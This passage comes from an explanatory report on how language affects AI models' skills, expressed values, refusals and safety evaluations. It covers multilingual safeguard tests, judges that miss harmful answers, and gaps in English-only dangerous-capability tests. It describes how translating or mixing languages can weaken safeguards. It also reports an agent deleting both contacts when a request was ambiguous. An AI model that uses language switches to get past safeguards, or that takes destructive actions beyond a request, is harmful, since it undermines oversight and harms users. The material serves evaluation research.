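- Colonel Blotto, where they divide 20 units among three battlefields;
- Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards;
- the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they choose whether to cooperate.

The eight languages were English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. The models were Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 3B, all small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

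The score for language A against language B is the win-loss margin:

margin = (W − L) / N

W and L are the numbers of games that the copy using language A won and lost, and N is the total number of games, including draws. If English wins 440 of 800 games against Hebrew, loses 280 and draws 80, its margin is +0.20. Each language moves first in half the games, so the advantage of moving first cancels out. A language's mean margin is the average of its margins against the other seven languages.

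Self-play avoids differences in stored knowledge and question difficulty that can distort ordinary comparisons, because both copies of the model have the same parameters and play the same game against each other. If language made no difference, every margin would be close to zero. But the margin only compares languages within one model, so it doesn't measure how well the model plays overall.

Across 518,400 games, English had the best average for all three models, and Hebrew was always among the weakest. The gap in mean margin between the best and worst languages, averaged over the six games, was 0.28 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.56 for Ministral. The gap was largest in Colonel Blotto, averaging 1.07, and smallest in Kuhn poker, at 0.13.

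Some of these losses may come from arithmetic or formatting errors rather than weak strategy. The units in Colonel Blotto have to add up to exactly 20, and a player that fails to correct an invalid move loses immediately. In Kuhn poker, 9.3% of Ministral's moves were invalid in English and 20.9% in Hebrew.

### A winning strategy that models often fail to recall

Nim has a known winning strategy, so it can help separate recalling a method from carrying it out. The games started with piles of 3, 4 and 5 objects, and the player who took the last object won. To find the best move, a player writes the pile sizes in binary (011, 100 and 101) and adds them without carrying, which gives a nim-sum of 010. The winning move makes the nim-sum zero, and the only first move that does this is taking two objects from the pile of three. There are 12 legal first moves, so a player choosing at random would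 find the right one 8.3% of the time.

| Language | Qwen, best first move | Qwen, games won | Ministral, best first move | Ministral, games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.8% | 61.0% | 34.6% | 57.3% |
| Chinese | 74.3% | 69.8% | 20.8% | 58.1% |
| French | 24.6% | 58.3% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Hebrew | 4.0% | 42.7% | 10.8% | 48.9% |
| Arabic | 10.5% | 32.4% | 8.0% | 46.2% |

Gemma found the best first move at least 99% of the time in every language. Qwen and Ministral did little or no better than random choice in Hebrew and Arabic.

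Ministral named the winning strategy 538,093 times in English games, 14,610 times in Arabic games and 2,753 times in Hebrew games. It switched to Latin script while reasoning in only 3.7% of Arabic games and 1% of Hebrew games, but those games accounted for about 70% of the Arabic mentions and half of the Hebrew ones. The model has therefore stored the strategy but seldom recalls it in these languages. Mentions are only a rough measure of recall, because a model can repeat the name many times or use the strategy without naming it.

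Recalling the strategy isn't enough to play well. Qwen mentioned it about as often in French as in English, but in French it found the best first move less than a third as often.

These results show that language can limit a skill, but they give little reason to think English tests miss much. A language's mean margin correlated strongly with the model's score on Global-MMLU in that language (0.73 to 0.92, depending on the model), as expected if general proficiency explained most of the difference. The clearest exception in Nim is Qwen, which won more games in Chinese than in English. Small models may also be a poor guide to leading ones, and Cheng and colleagues caution against assuming the effects are the same at larger scales.

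### Changing only the reasoning language

In the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues prompted each copy to reason in the language of its game. A poor result in German could therefore mean that the model misread the German text or reasoned badly in German. To separate these explanations, they kept the game text in Gemma's weak language and changed only the reasoning language. The table shows the mean margins, with the language in brackets.

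| Game | Weak language throughout | Same game text, different reasoning language | Strong language throughout | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −0.22 (German) | +0.20 (English) | +0.25 (English) | 89.4% |
| SimpleTak | −0.21 (German) | +0.05 (English) | +0.22 (English) | 60.5% |
| Kuhn poker | −0.03 (Chinese) | −0.01 (French) | +0.02 (Spanish) | 49.3% |

In tic-tac-toe, Gemma played almost as well from a German board as from an English one when it reasoned in English, so most of the loss arose during reasoning. In SimpleTak, about 40% of the gap between German and English remained, so some of the loss probably came from reading the game or choosing the move. The percentage for Kuhn poker means little because the gap was only about 0.05.

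Reasoning in Spanish recovered just 17.0% of the gap in tic-tac-toe and 11.6% in SimpleTak, so switching away from German isn't enough by itself. The test covered only Gemma, and German was the weak language in both large recoveries. Hebrew and Arabic, which use non-Latin scripts, might give different results.

This result is compatible with the finding in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) that reasoning gaps come mainly from failures of understanding. A Swahili maths problem requires more careful reading than a tic-tac-toe board, which is mostly symbols. Models also tend to translate the problem into English before solving it, so they don't have to reason in Swahili.

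Reasoning in English seems common among agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), which covers eight models and 41 languages, reports that about 99% of the characters in agents' reasoning were basic Latin, even when the task was in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. When prompted to stop going through English, agents complied less than 1% of the time. Ordinary users may therefore rarely see the losses that Cheng and colleagues found when they made models reason in a weaker language.

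Training can also make those losses smaller. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine small models on automatically generated puzzles, giving them a bonus for reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. The average advantage of reasoning in English was only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The puzzle skills carried over well between languages. Training in English raised scores on the same kinds of puzzles by 25.9 points in English and by 17.3 points in Swahili, the language with the smallest gain.

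But English isn't always the better working language. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal and Feng (2026) had two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Aya-23-8B work together on questions in Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Making the copies communicate in English lowered accuracy by 13.0 points for Spanish and 30.6 for Hindi. Some of that loss may come from the scoring, since the copies working in English had to translate their answer back and match the reference exactly.

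### Harder puzzles and larger models

Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), in *XLGoBench*, tested four larger models on five kinds of puzzle in English and six other languages. In one puzzle, the model follows a sequence of keys through a building and names the room where it ends up. In another, it ranks players from their match results. A program builds each puzzle from a few sentence templates, which native speakers checked, and can make it as long as necessary. People and places have codes such as A1234, so unfamiliar names can't explain a gap between languages.

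All the models were almost perfect on the easiest puzzles in every language and failed on the hardest ones. Gaps between languages appeared only on puzzles of medium difficulty, where accuracy fell faster in other languages than in English. A test that is too easy or too hard for a model can therefore hide a real gap.

Jain and colleagues report the gap at the difficulty where it is largest, where Gemini 3 Flash was 53 points less accurate in Hindi than in English on the building puzzle, and 28 points less accurate in Chinese. Most models tended to reason in English even when the puzzle was in another language, so English reasoning doesn't always close the gap. The models may have lost details when moving between a long Hindi prompt and their English reasoning.

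GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, was about 25 points more accurate in Chinese than in English at finding the shortest chain of acquaintances between two people. This is the clearest case here of a skill that an English test would understate. It was the only one of 120 comparisons to favour a language other than English by more than the margin of error, while about half favoured English. GLM-5.1 showed no such advantage in Chinese on the other four puzzles.

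### Knowledge and reasoning across model generations

Newer models have improved more at transferring reasoning across languages than at transferring facts. Besides ECLeKTic, Bajpai and colleagues used two tests that rely more on reasoning, a set of 250 school maths problems and MMLU-ProX-Lite, which has 588 academic multiple-choice questions. They again estimated how much of its success rate a model keeps outside the source language, which is English for these tests.

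They divided the models into an older group, whose training data ended before January 2025, and a newer group. The median share rose from 90.7% in the older group to 97.6% in the newer one for maths, from 73.2% to 88.4% for the academic questions, and from 65.2% to 75.0% on ECLeKTic. In a second analysis, they allowed newer models that performed like older ones to be counted in the older group. The difference on ECLeKTic then disappeared, while the differences on the other two tests remained.

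Time isn't the only difference between the groups. All eight older models are open, while eight of the 12 newer configurations are commercial Gemini or Claude models. Comparing successive models from the same family is fairer:

| Model | Maths | Academic questions | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.3% | 77.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.4% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7% | 97.5% | 81.7% |
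| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.6% | 98.8% | 84.6% |

Gemma's gains on the two reasoning tests exceed the margins of error, but neither family's gain on ECLeKTic does. Gemini 3 Flash recalls far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Flash in every kind of comparison, yet its cross-lingual gap on ECLeKTic is slightly larger (8.0 points, compared with 6.4). A newer model can therefore recall many more facts without getting better at transferring them between languages.

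Two other results suggest that language affects factual recall and reasoning differently. Sharing a script with the source language raised the retained share by about 17 points on ECLeKTic but made almost no difference on the other tests. On the academic questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.9 points lower in other languages than in English with extended thinking off, but 1.9 points higher with it on.

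Some of the apparent progress may be due to contamination, since the test questions are more likely to be in newer models' training data. The maths test is also too easy to reveal much about the best models. The puzzles in XLGoBench show that gaps can reappear on harder problems.

### Agents in other languages

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a test in which agents use email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% of tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in ten other languages. GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from 68.4% to 58.5%. Across seven agents, all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the gap between English and the average for the other languages ranged from 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points.

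Part of Claude's gap came from inconsistency, since the gap shrank from 14.0 points with one attempt to 9.1 with three. Most of the other agents kept failing the same tasks, so further attempts didn't help them. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude's gap to its own mistakes, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the grading.

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" but has two such contacts. In English, Claude asked which one to delete. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, where nouns needn't show whether they are singular or plural, Claude deleted both. Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation defect, though a native speaker's request could be just as ambiguous.

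Larger models didn't clearly close the gap. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, it grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. But the largest model also did much better in every language, and the two models' gaps are similar relative to their English scores. The smallest model's success rate in other languages was about 55% of its English rate, and the largest model's was about 60%.

In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with five leading models in 23 languages. All five completed fewer tasks in languages with little text online than in widely used ones. On one set of tasks, the models processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in the languages with little text as in English, so a fixed token limit would put those languages at a further disadvantage.

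*LoWAgent* (2026), which tests agents on websites, concludes that English-only evaluation can substantially overestimate what agents can do in such languages. The concern about hidden capability is the opposite, that evaluations underestimate what models can do. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), the best language varied by model. French was the strongest for Claude Opus 4.8 and the weakest for GLM-5.2. But some languages in the benchmark have only a few tasks, so these rankings are weak evidence that a model is more capable in one language than another.

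## How values and refusals change with language

Many questions about values have no correct answer, so a model that answers them differently in Arabic and English hasn't simply failed to recall a fact. In an informal test from March 2026, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6) rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive each is for society. The prompts were in four languages, and each score was the average of 20 answers.

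When prompted in Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. The shifts didn't always match what one might expect of a language's speakers. For example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored homosexuality relatively high in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost every topic between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

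Twenty answers are enough to show that a large difference isn't just random variation between attempts. But they all came from one wording in one translation, and another translation might have given different scores. A number from 0 to 100 is also a crude summary of a judgement, and it doesn't show how a model would treat the topic in an ordinary conversation. The two larger models' scores varied more between languages than the smaller models' did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

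### Stronger evidence that language matters

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) used many wordings and a much larger design, with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics such as immigration and AI regulation. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The passages for and against define a scale, and the "neutral point" is where the neutral passages fall on it. The scale comes from each model's own account of the two sides, so the researchers didn't have to decide what a neutral answer looks like.

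They then estimated how much each factor contributed to variation in the neutral point. Of the systematic variation, 62% involved the language, 26% came from the topic and 12% involved the model. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language made models more conservative on all topics. The pattern was similar across developers. The average of ten models predicted how the eleventh would vary by language and topic, with a correlation of 0.61.

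These percentages leave out about 88% of the total variation, which came from differences between passages written for the same model, language and topic, mainly because the prompts were worded differently. Any single score from the March test is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Language also affects how models describe people. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then to rate how positive their own descriptions were. The ratings varied with both the language and the developer's region. For example, models prompted in Russian were relatively favourable to people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. The two influences are hard to separate, because a Russian developer is likely to use more Russian training text.

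Similar differences appear in everyday use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) used Claude to label the values that three Claude models expressed in 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, the study found that Claude showed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask Claude to assess the same business plan may therefore form different views of how good it is.

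### Evidence that answers stay much the same

Other studies have found little effect. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They excluded models whose answers changed too easily with the wording, which left six of 15. The six showed no significant overall difference between English and the other languages, although their answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal changes when prompts about disputes between countries were in Russian, French or Chinese.

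For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper paid human translators to put 15 questions into five languages and posed them to three chatbots. The answers were mostly alike across languages, including on domestic violence and on how to respond to a gay son. One exception was DeepSeek, which tried to dissuade a user from attending a protest when asked in Chinese but not in English.

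The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement. Buyl and colleagues found that models took very similar positions in English, French and Spanish, so a study of Western European languages should find less variation than one that includes Arabic and Chinese. The type of question probably matters too. Piper saw more variation when models gave open-ended answers than when they only had to agree or disagree, and the large studies that found strong effects all used open-ended text.

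Reasoning could also make a model's answers more uniform across languages. Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about the questions in English and then translated its answer. Amayuelas and colleagues turned reasoning off wherever they could, so their results may overstate the differences that users of reasoning models see.

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave more than thirty models survey questions that humans had translated into eight European languages. All the models that had been trained to follow instructions and answered consistently seemed to answer differently depending on the language, but only on certain questions. An average over many questions can easily hide this effect.

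### Why values might vary

One explanation is that models absorb values from the text in each language. The best evidence comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models describe governments. In a large open training dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After further training on as few as 6,400 documents from such media, the open model Llama-2-13b gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time in Chinese.

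Commercial models behave as this explanation predicts. In a blinded comparison, human raters judged the Chinese answer about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's main language were also more favourable to its government where the media were less free. This result is a correlation, but together with the training experiment it strongly supports the explanation for political topics on which a state shapes much of the text.

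It is less clear that models absorb the values of a language's speakers more generally. Amayuelas and colleagues compared their results with data on cultural values and found no match beyond chance. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found only sparse and inconsistent links between native speakers' moral values and models' decisions in moral dilemmas.

Safety training could also produce differences between languages. Developers train models to avoid some opinions and decline some questions, and this training may work less well in languages with little data. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models with published developer reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in multiple languages. However, when Weeber and colleagues used only English text to train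 two models towards left-wing or right-wing views, the models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages tested. Training in English can therefore affect a model's opinions in other languages, at least closely related ones.

Some apparent differences in values may come from translation. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much by swapping words with similar meanings, such as "about" and "regarding", within one language. This moved the neutral point by 0.163 on their scale, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation could explain the whole language effect only if it moved the neutral point considerably more than swapping synonyms did, which is possible. Every model also received the same translations, so a poor one could have created a pattern that all the models share.

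Finally, a model may adapt its answers to its likely audience. A question in Japanese suggests a Japanese reader, much as speaking Chinese can remind a bilingual person of what Chinese speakers expect. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* reports that models emphasise independence or relationships with others to different degrees in different languages. Anthropic thinks conversational norms may be a reason for its own results and isn't sure how much of the variation is desirable.

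One way to test this explanation is to state the audience explicitly. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey items to 10 models in 11 languages, and also varied the cultural perspective that the prompt asked for. If asking in English for a Japanese perspective shifts answers as much as asking in Japanese does, the language may mainly be a cue about the audience.

None of these explanations clearly accounts for Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals in Hindi. Uneven safety training is the most obvious candidate, but a translation that made the request sound more sensitive could also have caused them.

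### A joint test of safeguards in ten languages

Refusals need separate testing, and someone has to judge the answers in every language. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise on this problem with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

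The exercise tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and human annotators checked its judgements.

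Human annotators judged that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English result. Protection against attempts to bypass safeguards was the weakest category. Privacy was an exception, because both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

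The automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement was also above 5% in Farsi, French and Korean. These errors are as large as the differences in safety between languages, so a study that relied on the judge alone could report a gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

The judge's most common error was accepting an answer because it began with a warning, even though harmful information followed. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. In one Japanese scenario, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The judge accepted the answer as factual and cautious, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

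The judge also missed many refusals in Farsi because it recognised refusals only at the start of an answer. Models answering in Farsi tended to explain themselves before declining, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite. In another case, the judge accepted an English story about a man with a Western name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which the man has an Afghan name.

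The results are only indicative. Vij and colleagues based their main results on a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. Some differences may also reflect the translations or local law. For example, one question about the copyright on a poem was harmless in Canada, where that copyright had expired.

### Separating the causes of unsafe answers

A higher rate of unsafe answers in one language doesn't show what went wrong. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues separate several causes with an item-response model, the same kind of tool that *The Masked Advantage* uses for knowledge:

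P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ, how safe the model is in general;
- δ, how much safer or less safe it is in this language;
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- γ, how much harder the language makes prompts in general;
- τ, how much harder this particular prompt is in this language;
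- α, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the model answers safely 88% of the time. In another language, the rate falls to 73% if γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.8. It falls just as far if δ is −1 and both γ and τ are zero. In the first case, most of the drop comes from one prompt, while in the second the model is less safe throughout that language.

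Comparing many models and prompts can distinguish these cases. If most models do unusually badly on one prompt in Thai, the estimate of τ rises. If one model does badly on most prompts in Thai while others don't, its δ falls. Zhang and colleagues used 315 prompts in ten languages and collected ten answers to each from 61 configurations (models run with different randomness settings). To keep the estimates on a common scale, they also chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language.

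Zhang and colleagues found that 22 configurations were least safe in English. These include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude, so they aren't 22 independent models, and the pattern seems to depend on the developer. It also appeared on a second set of prompts, but the researchers don't know what causes it.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered more in extreme cases. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, such as a request about hot-wiring a car that became one about warming it. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. That sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

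*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) had earlier reported a similar translation problem. Of 19 supposedly harmful Latvian prompts that models answered, two had become harmless in translation. Of the five models tested in the 24 official EU languages, two complied with harmful requests more often in languages with less text online, and none refused harmless requests more often in those languages.

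### When refusal and inability look alike

If a capability test counts refusals as wrong answers, its score is the compliance rate times the accuracy when the model complies. Differences in refusals can then create or hide differences between languages, as three invented cases show:

| | English | Other language | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses more in English | 60% × 70% = 42% | 95% × 70% = 66.5% | A hidden ability |
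| Refuses more in the other language | 100% × 70% = 70% | 60% × 70% = 42% | Less ability in the other language |
| Refuses more in the other language, but is more accurate there | 100% × 60% = 60% | 75% × 80% = 60% | No difference |

In the first case, the model is equally accurate in both languages, but the measure H would wrongly count a lapse in refusal as capability hidden by language. In the second case, the refusals look like ignorance. In the third, the model is more accurate in the other language, but refusals cancel out the advantage.

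Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in Hindi but not in the other languages of the March test, so scoring refusals as zero would have made it look hostile to every topic when asked in Hindi. By contrast, Piper found that chatbots sometimes refused borderline questions in English and French but generally answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Refusal rates in Chinese ranged from 10% to 60% for models developed in China and from 0% to 2.8% for models developed elsewhere. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the model's country of origin made a larger difference. Counting explicit refusals can miss cases where a model withholds an answer without saying so.

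Some models gave completely wrong answers instead of refusing. They disputed the question, left out the key facts or made something up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Such an answer alone doesn't show whether the model was withholding what it knew or had never learned it, because censorship also removes information from training text. Pan and Xu found much smaller differences between Chinese and other models on less sensitive questions, which suggests that missing data isn't the whole explanation.

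A model that fails to understand a prompt can also appear to refuse it, or at least to behave safely. In the joint exercise, a model misunderstood a French prompt designed to draw it into a forbidden subject and gave an irrelevant answer, which counted as acceptable. Zhang and colleagues looked for this problem in the Grok models and found that only 2.2% of the answers they checked reflected a failure to understand. Correcting for these failures changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. The problem may be larger in weaker models, since Vij and colleagues saw more irrelevant and meaningless answers in languages with little text online.

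Excluding refusals from the score removes only part of the distortion, because models don't refuse at random. If a model refuses the most hazardous questions in English and those are also the hardest, its English score will be based on an easier set of questions than its score in a language where it answers everything.

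## What this means for tests of dangerous capabilities

An English-only test of a dangerous capability misses knowledge that matters only if five things are true of the same piece of knowledge:

1. people have recorded it mainly in a language other than English;
2. the model has encoded it;
3. the model doesn't produce it when asked in English;
4. the model does produce it when asked in another language;
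5. it lets the user take a step that they couldn't have taken without the model.

The argument is weak for any single fact because all five conditions have to hold. If each held half the time, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But a weapons project draws on many facts. With 200 facts and the same odds, an English test would miss about six that help the user. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have estimated the real ones.

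### The evidence for each step

There is little public evidence that dangerous technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English. The Frontier Model Forum warns about such knowledge but gives no source or example. A result first published in Russian or Japanese may also be available in English because someone translated or rediscovered it. But the lack of public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a list of exceptions would be hazardous and researchers have good reason not to publish one.

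A leading model has probably stored much of the technical text freely available online. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all of even the rarest Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. But Wikipedia is an easy case, and a specialist report may appear in the training text once or not at all. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's web crawler doesn't access pages that require a password or sign-in, although the training data also includes private datasets.

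The clearest evidence that a model can store a fact and fail to produce it in English comes from invented facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. In the main experiment, each copy of a model learned the facts in one of five languages. Because the authors don't exist, the copy couldn't have read about them anywhere else. The copies of Qwen2.5-7B that learned the facts in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish scored 82 to 99 out of 100 when asked in that language, but only 8 to 16 when asked in English.

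Part of the difficulty was answering in English. When Xiang and colleagues asked questions in English but told the model to answer in the language it had learned the facts in, its score rose by 11 points for Chinese, 20 for Russian and 33 for German and Turkish. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three families of models, using 174 combinations of language and script. Training on new facts in one language raised the average likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 in that language. The increase was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. Some of the drop from 0.47 to 0.09 is unavoidable, since an answer can have several good translations and the test measured the likelihood of just one.

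These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for leading models, which are far larger and learn most facts from varied text rather than from repetition in one language. INCLUDE-2.0 suggests an access effect of only a few points for commercial models, even on facts from local sources. There appears to be no comparable figure for hazardous chemistry, biology or cyber security.

It is even less clear that the hidden knowledge would help anyone. A model is more likely to have stored a method if people have written a lot about it in Korean, but then a Korean reader has less need of a model to find it. People who can't search Korean sources themselves have the most to gain. They could use a translation program to ask in Korean, but they would first have to guess that Korean was worth trying, or work through several languages. They would also have to recognise the right answer.

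### The Frontier Model Forum's proposals

The Forum's brief, published on July 7, 2026, covers advanced cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is mostly about safeguards that attackers might evade by translating a request, mixing languages or writing in another script. But several of its proposals would also help evaluators look for hidden knowledge.

One proposal is to test the model separately from the finished product, which usually includes classifiers. If a harmful answer gets through in Telugu but not in English, testing the product alone can't show whether the model or the classifiers are responsible. If the model without classifiers answers the request in both languages, the classifiers are blocking it in English and need work in Telugu. Products built on the same model can differ considerably, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos do. Anthropic's *Introducing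 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cyber security safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The Forum also wants evaluators to measure uplift against a separate baseline in each language. The baseline should reflect the resources, expertise, time and tools that a user would have without the model, including what they could find with a web search in their own language. An invented example shows why this matters:

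| Language | Web search only | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Other language | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

Users complete more of the task in English, but the model improves their results twice as much in the other language. An evaluator who compared the 45% that users complete with the model in that language to the English baseline of 40% would report an uplift of only 5 points.

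No developer can test thoroughly in more than 7,000 languages, so the Forum suggests three tiers. The first would fully cover a few high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of threat actors, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. The second would offer basic coverage of additional languages. The third would include a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages and funding for research on them. Tests of whether attackers can get around safeguards would cover more languages, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

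These criteria suit a search for weak safeguards. To find hidden knowledge, an evaluator would also need to consider which languages hold the relevant literature. A language with few speakers but a strong research tradition in one field could matter more for that field than one with hundreds of millions of speakers. The brief comes closest to this point when it lists "technical domains" among the things coverage should account for.

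The Forum describes a shortage of tests and of people to run them. Suitable material in other languages is often unavailable, hard to access or not annotated by experts. Writing or grading a test requires native fluency and deep knowledge of the field, and few people have both. Export controls can restrict who may see the questions. Hazardous details could also leak through each additional translator, annotation platform or machine translation service.

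Translating an existing English test avoids some of this work, but it is a poor way to look for hidden knowledge. People who write English tests mostly ask about things they know from English sources, so a translated test is unlikely to include a question about something recorded only in Japanese. Tests that native speakers write from scratch would be better at finding such knowledge. The Forum prefers these tests, mainly because translated ones can sound unnatural, shift in meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent.

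### What developers report

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports testing Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. But for chemical and biological capabilities, it doesn't say which language it used in the expert red teaming, the long virology tasks or the multimodal virology test. It probably used English, though the card doesn't confirm this. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warns that "output quality varies by language".

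The results for harmful requests combine all seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses were harmless. The average would be about the same if 97% of responses were harmless in six languages and 81% in the seventh, assuming equal numbers of prompts in each. The Forum recommends reporting results by language for this reason.

To reduce refusals in the capability tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training. This version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions. Comparing languages would be much more reliable with a version like this, because higher scores in Swahili, for example, would be less likely to come from weaker refusals.

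A language gap would probably not have changed Anthropic's main decisions about Mythos 5.1. The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to produce known weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic already treats the model as having this capability and applies the corresponding safeguards, so a higher score in another language would make no difference.

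The higher threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 doesn't meet it. It cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and errors that only experts would catch. Recalling more facts in another language wouldn't fix most of these. It could help a little with the last two, because reviewers found that some of the model's figures were guesses.

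Some English scores on cyber security tests are already close to the maximum. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a test involving the Firefox browser, so another language could add at most 2 percentage points. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber security capability under its safety framework. English-only tests are more likely to lead to a wrong decision about a smaller or less capable model whose score falls just below a threshold.

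Government involvement is at an early stage. The Forum reports that the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The Forum regards national AI safety institutes as natural partners because they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. The joint exercise led by Singapore is a step in this direction, but it tested safeguards, not whether models could give serious help with weapons. Outside evaluators test Anthropic's models under its framework for complying with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the system card's summary of their role doesn't mention languages.

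### English sources, translation and search

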